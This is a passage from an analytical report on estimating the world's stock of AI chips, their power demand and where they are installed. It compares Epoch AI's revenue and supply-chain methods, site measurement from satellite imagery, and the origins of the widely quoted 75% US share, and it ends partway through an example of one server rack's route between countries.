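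A likely reason for the difference is the division by 0.57, which assigned 2.9 GW of chip power to companies other than Nvidia and AMD. Google was the largest of those companies, and Epoch AI's quarterly sales table from January 2026 implies only about 0.9 GW for the TPUs it bought in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia and AMD used more of the 2024 wafers, about 236,000 compared with de Vries-Gao's 191,000, which leaves fewer for everyone else. TSMC's capacity does not explain the difference, because it did nearly double, to around 640,000 wafers in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 377,000 of them, or about 59%.

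The Nvidia figures agree much better. De Vries-Gao's wafer figures imply 5.21 million Nvidia chips in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's table, built from revenue, adds up to 5.13 million. But de Vries-Gao split Nvidia's 2023 wafers equally between Hopper and the older Ampere generation, for lack of better information. That gave 774,000 Ampere chips, while Epoch AI has 286,000. De Vries-Gao's Hopper count is about 500,000 lower than Epoch AI's, so the errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips. They cancel less well in total computing power, because an Ampere chip has about a third as much as an H100.

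Another assumption, the number of working Blackwell chips per wafer, would have distorted estimates for later years. Blackwell chips have two processor dies and need larger interposers, and TSMC had yield problems when it began packaging them. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected 14 working chips per wafer, but de Vries-Gao cautiously assumed seven. Nvidia has since disclosed that it shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. At seven per wafer, those would have needed 429,000 wafers, more than Nvidia's Blackwell wafers in 2024 and its entire estimated wafer use in 2025 combined, so 14 is much closer to the actual number.

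It also explains why power can grow as fast as packaging capacity even though each wafer now yields fewer chips. The 29 Hopper chips on a wafer are rated at about 20 kilowatts (kW) in total, and 14 of the latest Blackwell chips, at 1,400 W each, come to almost the same.

### Why packaging and memory set the tighter limit

A component's total supply sets a close upper limit on the number of AI chips only if AI chips use most of it. This matters if an analyst starts from the other components AI chips need, processor wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10% of the most advanced processor wafers. The total CoWoS capacity was therefore enough for about 15% more chips than these companies made, while the total supply of advanced wafers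 was enough for about ten times as many.

Apple probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined, so a small error in AI's share of wafers would cause a large error in the estimated number of chips. If the true share were 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would rise by a fifth. Epoch AI published a figure of about 12% in another analysis, which assumed a longer delay between making a processor and selling the finished chip.

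The tightest limit shifted from CoWoS packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could use it, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because the newest Blackwell chip, the B300, carries 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 80 in the H100. The 97% is less certain than the annual figure because it depends on when Nvidia bought the memory in its year-end inventory.

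Assuming that TSMC's packaging lines were always full would have given a nearly correct chip count for early 2025, but up to a fifth too many chips for the rest of the year. Packaging capacity sets an upper limit on output, and actual output is close to that limit only when packaging is the bottleneck.

Epoch AI checks its sales estimates against these supply figures by calculating how many wafers and how much memory the chips would have needed. Its simulations for 2025 give about a 0% chance that the chips needed more CoWoS wafers than existed, and about a 5% chance that they needed more HBM than existed. J.P. Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. The gap is wider for Google's chip partner Broadcom in 2025, where the bank estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for TPUs, though the bank's figure may include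 chips for other customers. The bank's estimates are useful support, but it doesn't publish its method and may rely on some of the same industry reports as Epoch AI.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's main method starts with money. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing hardware from networking equipment. Epoch AI divides the computing revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides each part by an estimated price:

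chips of one model = computing revenue × that model's share ÷ average price

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed a lot about its sales. Sales of the H20, a weakened Hopper chip for the Chinese market, were $4.6 billion, or about 13% of computing revenue, which was therefore about $35 billion. Blackwell accounted for nearly 70% of that revenue, and the H100 and H200 for most of the rest. The table below uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges and treats every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200.

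| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 658,000 | 2.53 | 1.67 million H100e |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 1.00 | 0.23 million H100e |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 million H100e |
| Total | $35 billion | | 1.29 million | | 1.96 million H100e |

The H20 makes up almost a third of the chips but only 3% of the computing power, so an error in its price hardly affects the total. The price of Blackwell matters far more. The estimate is 742,000 Blackwell chips at $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, and 583,000 at $42,000, the top. The difference is about 400,000 H100e. Nvidia doesn't publish prices, and the evidence on them is mixed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at $3.2 million to $3.5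 million, while HSBC put it at $2.6 million. Part of the rack price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and for parts supplied by server makers such as Dell.

In its full model, Epoch AI also removes the few per cent of computing revenue that comes from software and cloud services. Nvidia's quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spreads each quarter's sales evenly over its months and reassigns them to calendar quarters.

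Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so estimates of their number start from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and said that custom processors made up 65% of it in one quarter. If that share held all year, they brought in $13 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin, and gets $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7. The whole $12 billion would have bought 2.9 million v6e chips or one million v7s, but their total computing power would have been much closer, at 2.7 million and 2.3 million H100e. The number of TPUs is therefore much less certain than their computing power, although a large share of the older v5p, which gives less performance for the money, would lower both figures.

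AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies on occasional disclosures, such as AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, whose chips TSMC no longer makes, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI's largest known error was its January 2026 estimate that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had used satellite images and company statements to count the chips at two large campuses, then scaled up by the share of all Trainium2 chips that it thought those campuses held. In a note in the January dataset, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments had passed two million. On 5 February Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match, which removed about 700,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the current world total.

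### The check against Nvidia's own count

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwell GPUs through October, not counting sales to China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure amounts to three million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

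| | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Computing power | 11.6 million H100e | 10.7 million H100e | −7% |

The model's total number of chips is almost exactly right, but it includes too many of the weaker Hopper chips and too few of the stronger Blackwell ones, so its estimate of computing power is about 7% too low. Rounding can explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, since 2.54 million chips would be about five million dies, not six. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Alternatively, Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, less powerful Blackwell models than Epoch AI assumed, in which case the gap in computing power would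 be smaller than 7%.

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than the Blackwell result because Epoch AI was partly checking the model against a disclosure it had already used. Huang also said that the four million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, and Epoch AI took this into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. Neither result covers the H20 or other chips for China, which Huang left out.

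Still, an error of 7% is small for figures of this kind. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters mostly span a factor of two. The evidence is best for Nvidia, and Amazon is the only other designer that has published enough to allow a similar test.

### Thirty gigawatts and the 2.5 multiplier

To estimate the power these chips need, Epoch AI multiplies the number of each model by its power rating, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by 2.5. The final figure of about 30 GW therefore implies combined chip ratings of about 12 GW. The multiplier covers servers, networking, cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI took it from a data centre with GB200 servers and applies it to every chip, from the A100 to the B300.

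Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) provides data to test this. It lists server power per GPU as 1,833 W for the GB200 and 1,944 W for the GB300, the server version of the B300. The table below adds 14% for other IT equipment, as for the H100, and uses the same peak overheads of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

| Chip | Power rating | IT power | Multiplier at 1.2 | Multiplier at 1.4 |
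|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,454 W | 2.49 | 2.91 |
| B200 in a GB200 server | 1,200 W | 2,090 W | 2.09 | 2.44 |
| B300 in a GB300 server | 1,400 W | 2,216 W | 1.90 | 2.22 |

A multiplier of 2.5 is right for an H100 at a hyperscaler and for a GB200 at a less efficient site. For a B300 it is too high, by 32% at an overhead of 1.2 and by 13% at 1.4. The chip accounts for 55% of the server's power with the H100 but 72% with the B300, so the server's other equipment adds proportionally less.

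The error was small at the end of 2025 because the world still had many H100s. Epoch AI's modelled Nvidia stock in October 2025 was 4.3 million Hoppers, 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. The average multiplier for this mix is 2.24 at an overhead of 1.2 and 2.62 at 1.4. If other designers' chips had similar multipliers, the 30 GW estimate should be between 27 and 31 GW. That assumption is hard to check because Epoch AI has no server measurements for TPUs and uses the GB200's ratio instead. Google and Amazon are hyperscalers, so that ratio would give their chips a multiplier of about 2.1, which is a reason to favour the lower end of the range.

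As B300s replace H100s, a fixed multiplier of 2.5 increasingly overestimates power. The B300 accounted for over half of the world's spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's price data. For chips sold since then, a multiplier of 1.9 to 2.2 would be better until Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, makes up a large share of sales. Epoch AI says elsewhere that a site draws "roughly twice" the combined rating of its chips.

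Part of the 30 GW figure was also extrapolated, because Nvidia, Google and AMD had not yet published full results for the last quarter of 2025.

### What supply accounts miss or count at the wrong time

Packaging data leave out AI chips that TSMC does not package, mainly those designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Epoch AI adds Huawei and Cambricon separately but leaves out several smaller makers, whose chips it thinks provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power in total. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel hoped to sell at least 200,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 by its specifications, but it probably sold far fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of the year. Microsoft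 has published little about its Maia chips. If the missing share were as high as 10%, the true total would be about 11% above the recorded one.

Unsold chips appear in packaging data but not in revenue. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once exports were approved. They equal 3–4% of all the AI computing power sold by then. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s when the United States blocked their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divides this by the manufacturing cost per chip, because companies value inventory at cost, and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Dividing by the selling price would have given about a quarter as many. Because the H20 is much less powerful than the H100, the whole batch equals only about 100,000 H100e.

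Timing causes larger errors. TSMC starts packaging a chip about eight weeks before its sale, and Epoch AI allows another half a quarter to two quarters between the sale and the start of operation. A chip in the packaging figures for December may therefore start work anywhere from March to August of the following year. If the stock of chips sold tripled at a steady rate through 2025, the share not yet running at the end of the year would have been:

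| Delay between sale and operation | Share of chips sold but not yet running | Running, out of 20 million H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 13% | 17.4 million H100e |
| One quarter | 24% | 15.2 million H100e |
| Two quarters | 42% | 11.5 million H100e |

The range is wider than the uncertainty about sales, so the delay deserves at least as much attention as the price of a Blackwell chip. A shortage of finished buildings or grid connections would lengthen the delay.

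Counting retired chips also inflates the estimates, but by much less so far. Epoch AI never removes a chip from its total, although it expects chips to last only three to six years. Its January 2026 table lists about 1.6 million H100e sold before 2024, mostly Nvidia's. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the computing total would fall by only 8% and the power total by about 12%, because older chips need more electricity for the same computing. Many of these chips are probably still in use, so the true errors are smaller. They will grow when owners retire the chips from the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025.

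A total based on sales for the end of 2025 omits small makers and unsold stock, which would add perhaps 5–15% to the number of chips in existence. As an estimate of computing power in operation, however, the total is probably too high, because the installation delay outweighs these omissions in most cases.

### The latest world total

By the end of 2025, the designers that Epoch AI tracks had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), more than half of it that year. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million H100e. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated 18 November 2026) puts the number of physical chips at about 20 million too. The two numbers match by coincidence, because millions of powerful Blackwell chips offset millions of weaker TPUs and older GPUs.

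Growth rates for AI computing power are easy to confuse because some refer to the stock of chips and others to the amount added each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. On 29 October 2026 it reported that quarterly additions had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, when Nvidia first sold its H100 chip in large numbers, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, for which the company had recorded no sales by the end of July 2026.

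Epoch AI once estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019, and in January 2026 it estimated that the computing power of all designers' chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Both figures are still in circulation, but neither is a good guide to current growth because they are averages over longer periods that include both slower years and the surge of 2023.

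Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the newest annual figure, reporting on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million at the end of 2026. Recent sales make this extrapolation plausible. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. If worldwide additions had kept growing at 2.5 times a year, Broadcom's shipments would be a little over a fifth of the capacity added that quarter.

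Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips are more efficient. If the extra 32 million H100e were as efficient as B300s, they would need about 28 GW of IT power, or 34 to 39 GW with cooling and losses. Together with the 30 GW for chips from earlier years, all chips sold by the end of 2026 would need around 65 GW at full load. Multiplying 30 GW by the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity would give 78 GW, which is about a fifth too high.

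## Estimating the world's AI data centres from the sites that can be seen

Chip sales show how much AI hardware exists but not where it is. To locate it, analysts look for individual data centres, measure the ones they find and scale up to allow for the rest. The resulting world total adds little to the estimate from chip sales, because analysts use those sales to decide how far to scale up. The site records are more useful for dividing the total between countries, but only if researchers have found a similar share of each country's capacity.

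### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, which often give only a rough location. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of newly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when a search in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

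Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: box-shaped cooling units with fans on top, placed outside or on the roof; a row of backup generators along the building; and an electrical substation nearby. Substations are harder to see in China, where they are often inside a building with only the cables showing, than in the United States, where they usually stand in the open. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

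Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much IT power a building can support. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power of the site follows from the number of units:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

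The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. It is greater than one but smaller than the peak overhead.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit states that they can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and by the industry's standard conversion every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 W of heat:

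144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. If none of the towers are spares and the peak overhead is 1.2, the value Epoch AI usually uses for Google, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Larger errors are possible because, according to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site recorded at 100 MW has about an 80% chance of having a true IT power between 71 and 140 MW. This may be optimistic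 for new sites, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the same reference figures.

Converting power into computing adds a second uncertainty, because Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site uses from what its owner was buying one quarter earlier. For example, it assigns B200s to a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations to a Google site that opened in early 2026. A wrong guess can cause a larger error than measuring power usually does, since a megawatt of B200s at Helios provides almost 1.8 times as much computing as a megawatt of H100s.

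### From recorded sites to a world total

Dividing recorded capacity by the coverage ratio gives the right answer if the compiler has measured the recorded sites correctly, the world total used to calculate the coverage ratio is right, and the missing sites resemble the recorded ones.

Measurement error is the smallest problem with the world estimate, because errors at different sites partly cancel. If the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database were equally large and their errors independent, the total would have a four-in-five chance of being within 3–4% of the truth. For a country with five recorded sites, the same calculation gives a margin of about 15%. Errors shared by many sites do not cancel, however. For instance, if Epoch AI's default peak overhead for American hyperscalers were too low, its estimates of facility power would be too low at every site where it used that default.

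The world total matters more, because Epoch AI's coverage estimate of 46% depends on it. If the true total were 10% higher, coverage would be 42%, and dividing by 46% would give a total that was too low by the same proportion as the original estimate. The delay between selling and installing chips also affects coverage, because the 46% refers to computing power in operation. Because the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, an extra three months of delay would cut the operating total by about a fifth and raise coverage from 46% to 58%.

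Epoch AI's database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing power. Older sites tend to have older chips, which do less computing per watt, so the database probably covers a smaller share of the world's AI power than of its AI computing. If the recorded sites averaged 1,200 H100e per megawatt, like Helios, and the missing ones averaged 680, like a site full of H100s, coverage of 46% by computing would be only 33% by power. Dividing the recorded megawatts by 0.46 would then underestimate the world's AI power by almost 30%.

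Large, fast projects also attract more attention. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) used Epoch AI's database to estimate how long American data centres take to start operating. The time averaged 13 months for sites that generate their own power and 25 months for those that rely on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because they thought the database might over-represent unusually large and quick projects.

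Unequal coverage across countries distorts a country's estimated share of the world total, but the size of the coverage ratio does not. Figures for ordinary data centres show how unequal coverage can be. A table in Haag (2025), *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a staff note for the US Federal Reserve, lists 5,381 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. It also gives 33.4 million installed servers in the United States and 21.2 million in China, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The average Chinese data centre would therefore hold nearly eight times as many servers as the average American one, unless the directory has missed many Chinese sites. Chinese sites may well be larger, but an eightfold difference is hard to believe. An analyst who estimated China's servers by multiplying its listed sites by the American average would get about an eighth of the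 number in the table.

### The 2025 study behind the 75% figure

The most widely quoted estimate of the American share comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compiled data on more than 500 systems. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025 this threshold was about 2,000 H100e. The compilers ran automated Google searches for every 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract the names of systems from over 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand.

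They measured performance mainly in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. The systems operating in March 2025 were distributed as follows:

| | 16-bit performance | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 110,000 |
| European Union | 0.56 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,000 |

The United States had about 75% of the recorded 16-bit performance and China about 15%. Measured in H100e, the American share would be nearer 80% and the Chinese share nearer 10%. A likely reason is that the compilers had only 16-bit performance figures for some Chinese systems, and a system without an 8-bit figure gets about half the H100e it would otherwise have.

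Coverage is only 10–20%, so a few systems have a large effect. xAI's Colossus supplied over a fifth of the American total, and without it the American share would have been 70%. China's recorded share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%. The paper does not establish whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

Coverage also varied greatly between types of chip:

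| Chip | Share of estimated production in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 0% |

The compilers' search terms included "H100 cluster" and "A100 cluster" but not the H800, A800 or H20, the versions Nvidia made for China. This may have widened the gap. They also left out 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owned, because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place. But they also recorded fewer than 100,000 of Google's four million or more TPUs, and none of the 200,000 H100s that Amazon reportedly acquired in 2024. The dataset misses large numbers of both Chinese-owned and American-owned chips, and the table alone does not show which omission is larger.

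The compilers nevertheless considered the distribution "broadly representative". Their best evidence was a comparison with IDC's figures for China, which put their coverage there at 10% to 14% from 2020 to 2023 and 20% in 2024. They also found a plausible system for about half of the world's 25 largest training runs and about two-thirds of the largest Chinese ones. But training runs are a weak test, because many Chinese chips run models for users rather than train them.

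### How a share of the dataset became a share of the world

In its abstract, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives the United States about 75% of the performance "in our dataset", but in its conclusion it gives the country the same share of global AI supercomputer performance. Later writers mostly repeated the global claim, sometimes with 74% after an update to the data.

In work that the Federal Reserve published in October 2025, Haag wrote that the United States controlled an estimated 74% of "global high-end AI compute", compared with 14% for China and 4.8% for the European Union. Haag states in a note under the accompanying chart that the data cover 10–20% of the world total, and in an appendix that indicators of China's high-end computing are unreliable. Neither warning appears in the main text. The word "controlling" also suggests ownership, but the dataset assigns systems to countries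 by location.

In January 2026, the White House's economic advisers estimated that 74% of the world's AI computing capacity was in the United States as of May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). In February, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) were more cautious with the same dataset in a second Federal Reserve note, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. They did not give a US share, repeated the 10–20% coverage figure, described the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned systems because they had too little information.

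Phillips-Robins and colleagues cited the American share three times in June 2026, each time as a fact about the world and without mentioning coverage. One mention comes just after a statement that Google holds about a quarter of global AI computing power, but the Google figure counts chips by owner, while the American share counts them by location.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used the share in a calculation with consequences for policy. A US rule of January 2026 allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China, up to half the number shipped for use in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) wrote that roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and applied that share to H200 sales. Its result implies sales of about 2.1 million H200s:

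2.1 million × 75% × 50% = 787,500 chips

Each percentage point in the American share changes this limit by 10,500 chips. A 75% share is probably too low for the H200, even if it is exactly right for all AI computing, because American export rules had kept the H200 out of China. Among the recorded systems outside China, the American share is 89%, which would raise the limit to about 930,000. IFP allowed for an American share of H200s above 75% and set an upper bound of about one million.

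EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, repeats in a footnote the warning that the dataset's coverage may be limited, "especially in China". For its own estimates, the paper assumes an American share of 50% instead of relying on the dataset's figure.

### How much unequal coverage could change the share

The effect of uneven coverage is easy to calculate. Let *k* be American coverage divided by Chinese coverage, and suppose that coverage in the rest of the world matches American coverage. If the United States has 75% of the recorded performance, the rest of the world has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In units of 10²⁰ FLOP/s:

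US share = 9.1 ÷ (9.1 + 1.9*k* + 1.1)

If the compilers found the same proportion of systems in both countries, *k* is 1 and the American share is 75%. If the proportion they found in China was only a third as large, *k* is 3, China's 1.9 becomes 5.7, and the American share falls to 57%.

| Coverage outside the United States | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the United States | 75% | 16% | 9% |
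| Half as high in China | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| A third as high in China | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| A third as high in every other country | 50% | 31% | 19% |

All of these cases are compatible with the recorded data and with the compilers' 10–20% range for overall coverage. For example, if the compilers had found 15% of American capacity and 5% of Chinese capacity, they would have found about 11% of the world's.

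For China, chip accounts are strong evidence against the lower rows of the table. They put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or around 6% of the world total. This share is not directly comparable with the dataset's 15% because it is based on who owns the chips instead of where they are, includes chips in small installations, excludes smuggled chips, and refers to a date ten months later. China's share may have fallen during 2025 as American companies bought Blackwell chips that China could not legally import.

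But these differences are too small to make the 36% case plausible. Assuming steady growth, the world had about eight million H100e at the start of March 2025. If Chinese companies had already owned the 1.16 million H100e that the chip accounts show for the end of the year, their share would have been about 15%. A 36% share would have required 2.9 million, or 1.7 million more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, but smuggling would have to be many times larger to account for the difference. Foreign companies' chips in China would also have to be counted, but these are unlikely to number in the millions.

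IDC's total for China at the end of 2024, 7.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equals the 16-bit performance of about 730,000 H100s, or 11% of the roughly 6.7 million H100e that the tracked designers had sold worldwide by then. This comparison and the previous one both suggest that the compilers found at least as large a share of China's capacity as of the world's.

However, American companies own many chips in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, so a low Chinese share does not show that the United States hosts a high one. If China hosted 10% of the world's AI computing power, the chip accounts would look the same whether the United States hosted 60% or 80%, as long as American companies owned the 20-point difference. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* describes Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, by company and country, as similar to the earlier 75%. If those estimates count chips by owner,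 they cannot confirm the share by location.

### The November 2026 inventory

In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction from Epoch AI. They compiled a list of 9,946 data centres of all kinds, then tried to identify the AI ones. Of 451 candidate records, 181 had direct public evidence of AI hardware or of construction for AI. The researchers trained a statistical model to recognise similar sites from features such as power capacity, power per rack and the use of liquid cooling. They counted all of a confirmed site's electricity and multiplied a borderline site's electricity by a weight between zero and one.

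The researchers identified 13.8 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 GW, or 67%, was in the United States. Texas had 1.9 GW, Virginia 1.8 GW and Tennessee 1.1 GW. The world total is close to the 14.4 GW of facility power implied by de Vries-Gao's packaging estimate for 2023 and 2024. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the inventory has errors in both directions. It overstates the total by counting the whole capacity of mixed-use sites, including the part that serves ordinary websites and databases, and understates it by omitting sites that the researchers never found.

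The American share of 67% is compatible with 75% of computing performance, because the United States could have newer chips that do more work per watt. But the two studies support each other less strongly than their similar results suggest, because both depend on public records. Xie and colleagues did not treat a lack of evidence as proof that a listed site had no AI chips, but this precaution does not account for sites missing from the list. Their range for the world's AI electricity use in 2024, 54.8 to 59.1 TWh, allows for uncertainty about factors such as opening dates and how heavily operators use their sites, but not about missing sites, and it is far too narrow to be a range for the true total.

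Depending on what a dataset counts, a country with many mixed-use data centres but no famous AI campus can appear large or be absent. South Korea is an example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues listed it among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips. In the inventory, it is one of three countries, with the United States and China, that together account for 80% of the world's AI data-centre electricity. South Korea and China together account for 7.5 TWh of that.

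The 9.2 GW also seems to contradict EPRI, which put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025. EPRI reached that number by assuming a world total of 10 GW and an American share of 50%, not by counting American sites.

The 10 GW figure had reasonable support. AI used about 15% of the 415 TWh that the world's data centres consumed in 2024, an average of 7 GW. If the hardware draws 70% of its capacity on average, that implies about 10 GW of capacity. The research organisation RAND separately estimated 10.7 GW for the start of 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 6 GW from chip sales up to the middle of 2024, and EPRI extended this to about 9 GW for 2025.

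EPRI had weaker evidence for the 50%. It cited the 75% American share in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 45% American share of electricity use by all data centres, and the export controls on China. It also thought the American share was probably higher for AI than for data centres in general. An assumption of 50% is therefore near the bottom of the range its evidence suggests.

Comparing electricity use shows where the two estimates part:

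| | EPRI | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World AI electricity use, 2024 | 62 TWh | 57 TWh |
| World average draw | 7.1 GW | 6.5 GW |
| US share | 50% | 66% |
| US average draw | 3.6 GW | 4.3 GW |
| Average draw as a share of capacity | 70% | 47% |
| US capacity | 5 GW | 9.2 GW |

The estimates of world electricity use are within 10% of each other. The difference in the American share raises Xie and colleagues' estimate of US capacity by a third, and the difference in how fully operators use their capacity raises it by about another half. Xie and colleagues assume a new site takes time to fill. If it takes three years, for instance, they count only a third of its normal electricity use in the first year. Their 9.2 GW therefore includes capacity that was not yet fully in use, while EPRI's method comes closer to the power of the chips already running. With an American share of 66%, EPRI's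 method would give 6.7 GW.

The dates are also closer than they look. EPRI described its 5 GW as the capacity "today", but calculated it from electricity data for 2024 and an estimate for the start of 2025. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled at a steady rate during 2025, it nearly doubled between January and August. Power grows more slowly than computing, but American capacity was probably well above 5 GW by the time the paper came out. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* repeats the 5 GW as an estimate and the 50% as an assumption.

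## Working out which country a chip runs in

Researchers can directly determine which country a chip runs in only if they have found the data centre that houses it. For other chips, they rely on records of sales, trade and ownership. These records cover far more hardware, but they may give the country of a factory, a customer's head office or a border crossing instead of the country where the chip runs.

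### One server's route

Suppose an American cloud company wants a GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, for a data centre in Sweden, where it will rent the rack to a French AI developer. TSMC makes and packages the processors in Taiwan. Nvidia sells them to Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles servers for other firms. Foxconn mounts them on boards in Taiwan and ships the boards to its factory in Mexico, where workers build the rack. The cloud company brings the finished rack into the United States for testing and then sends it to Sweden.

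| Record | Country for this rack |
|---|---|
| TSMC's production | Taiwan |
| Nvidia's revenue by country | Taiwan |
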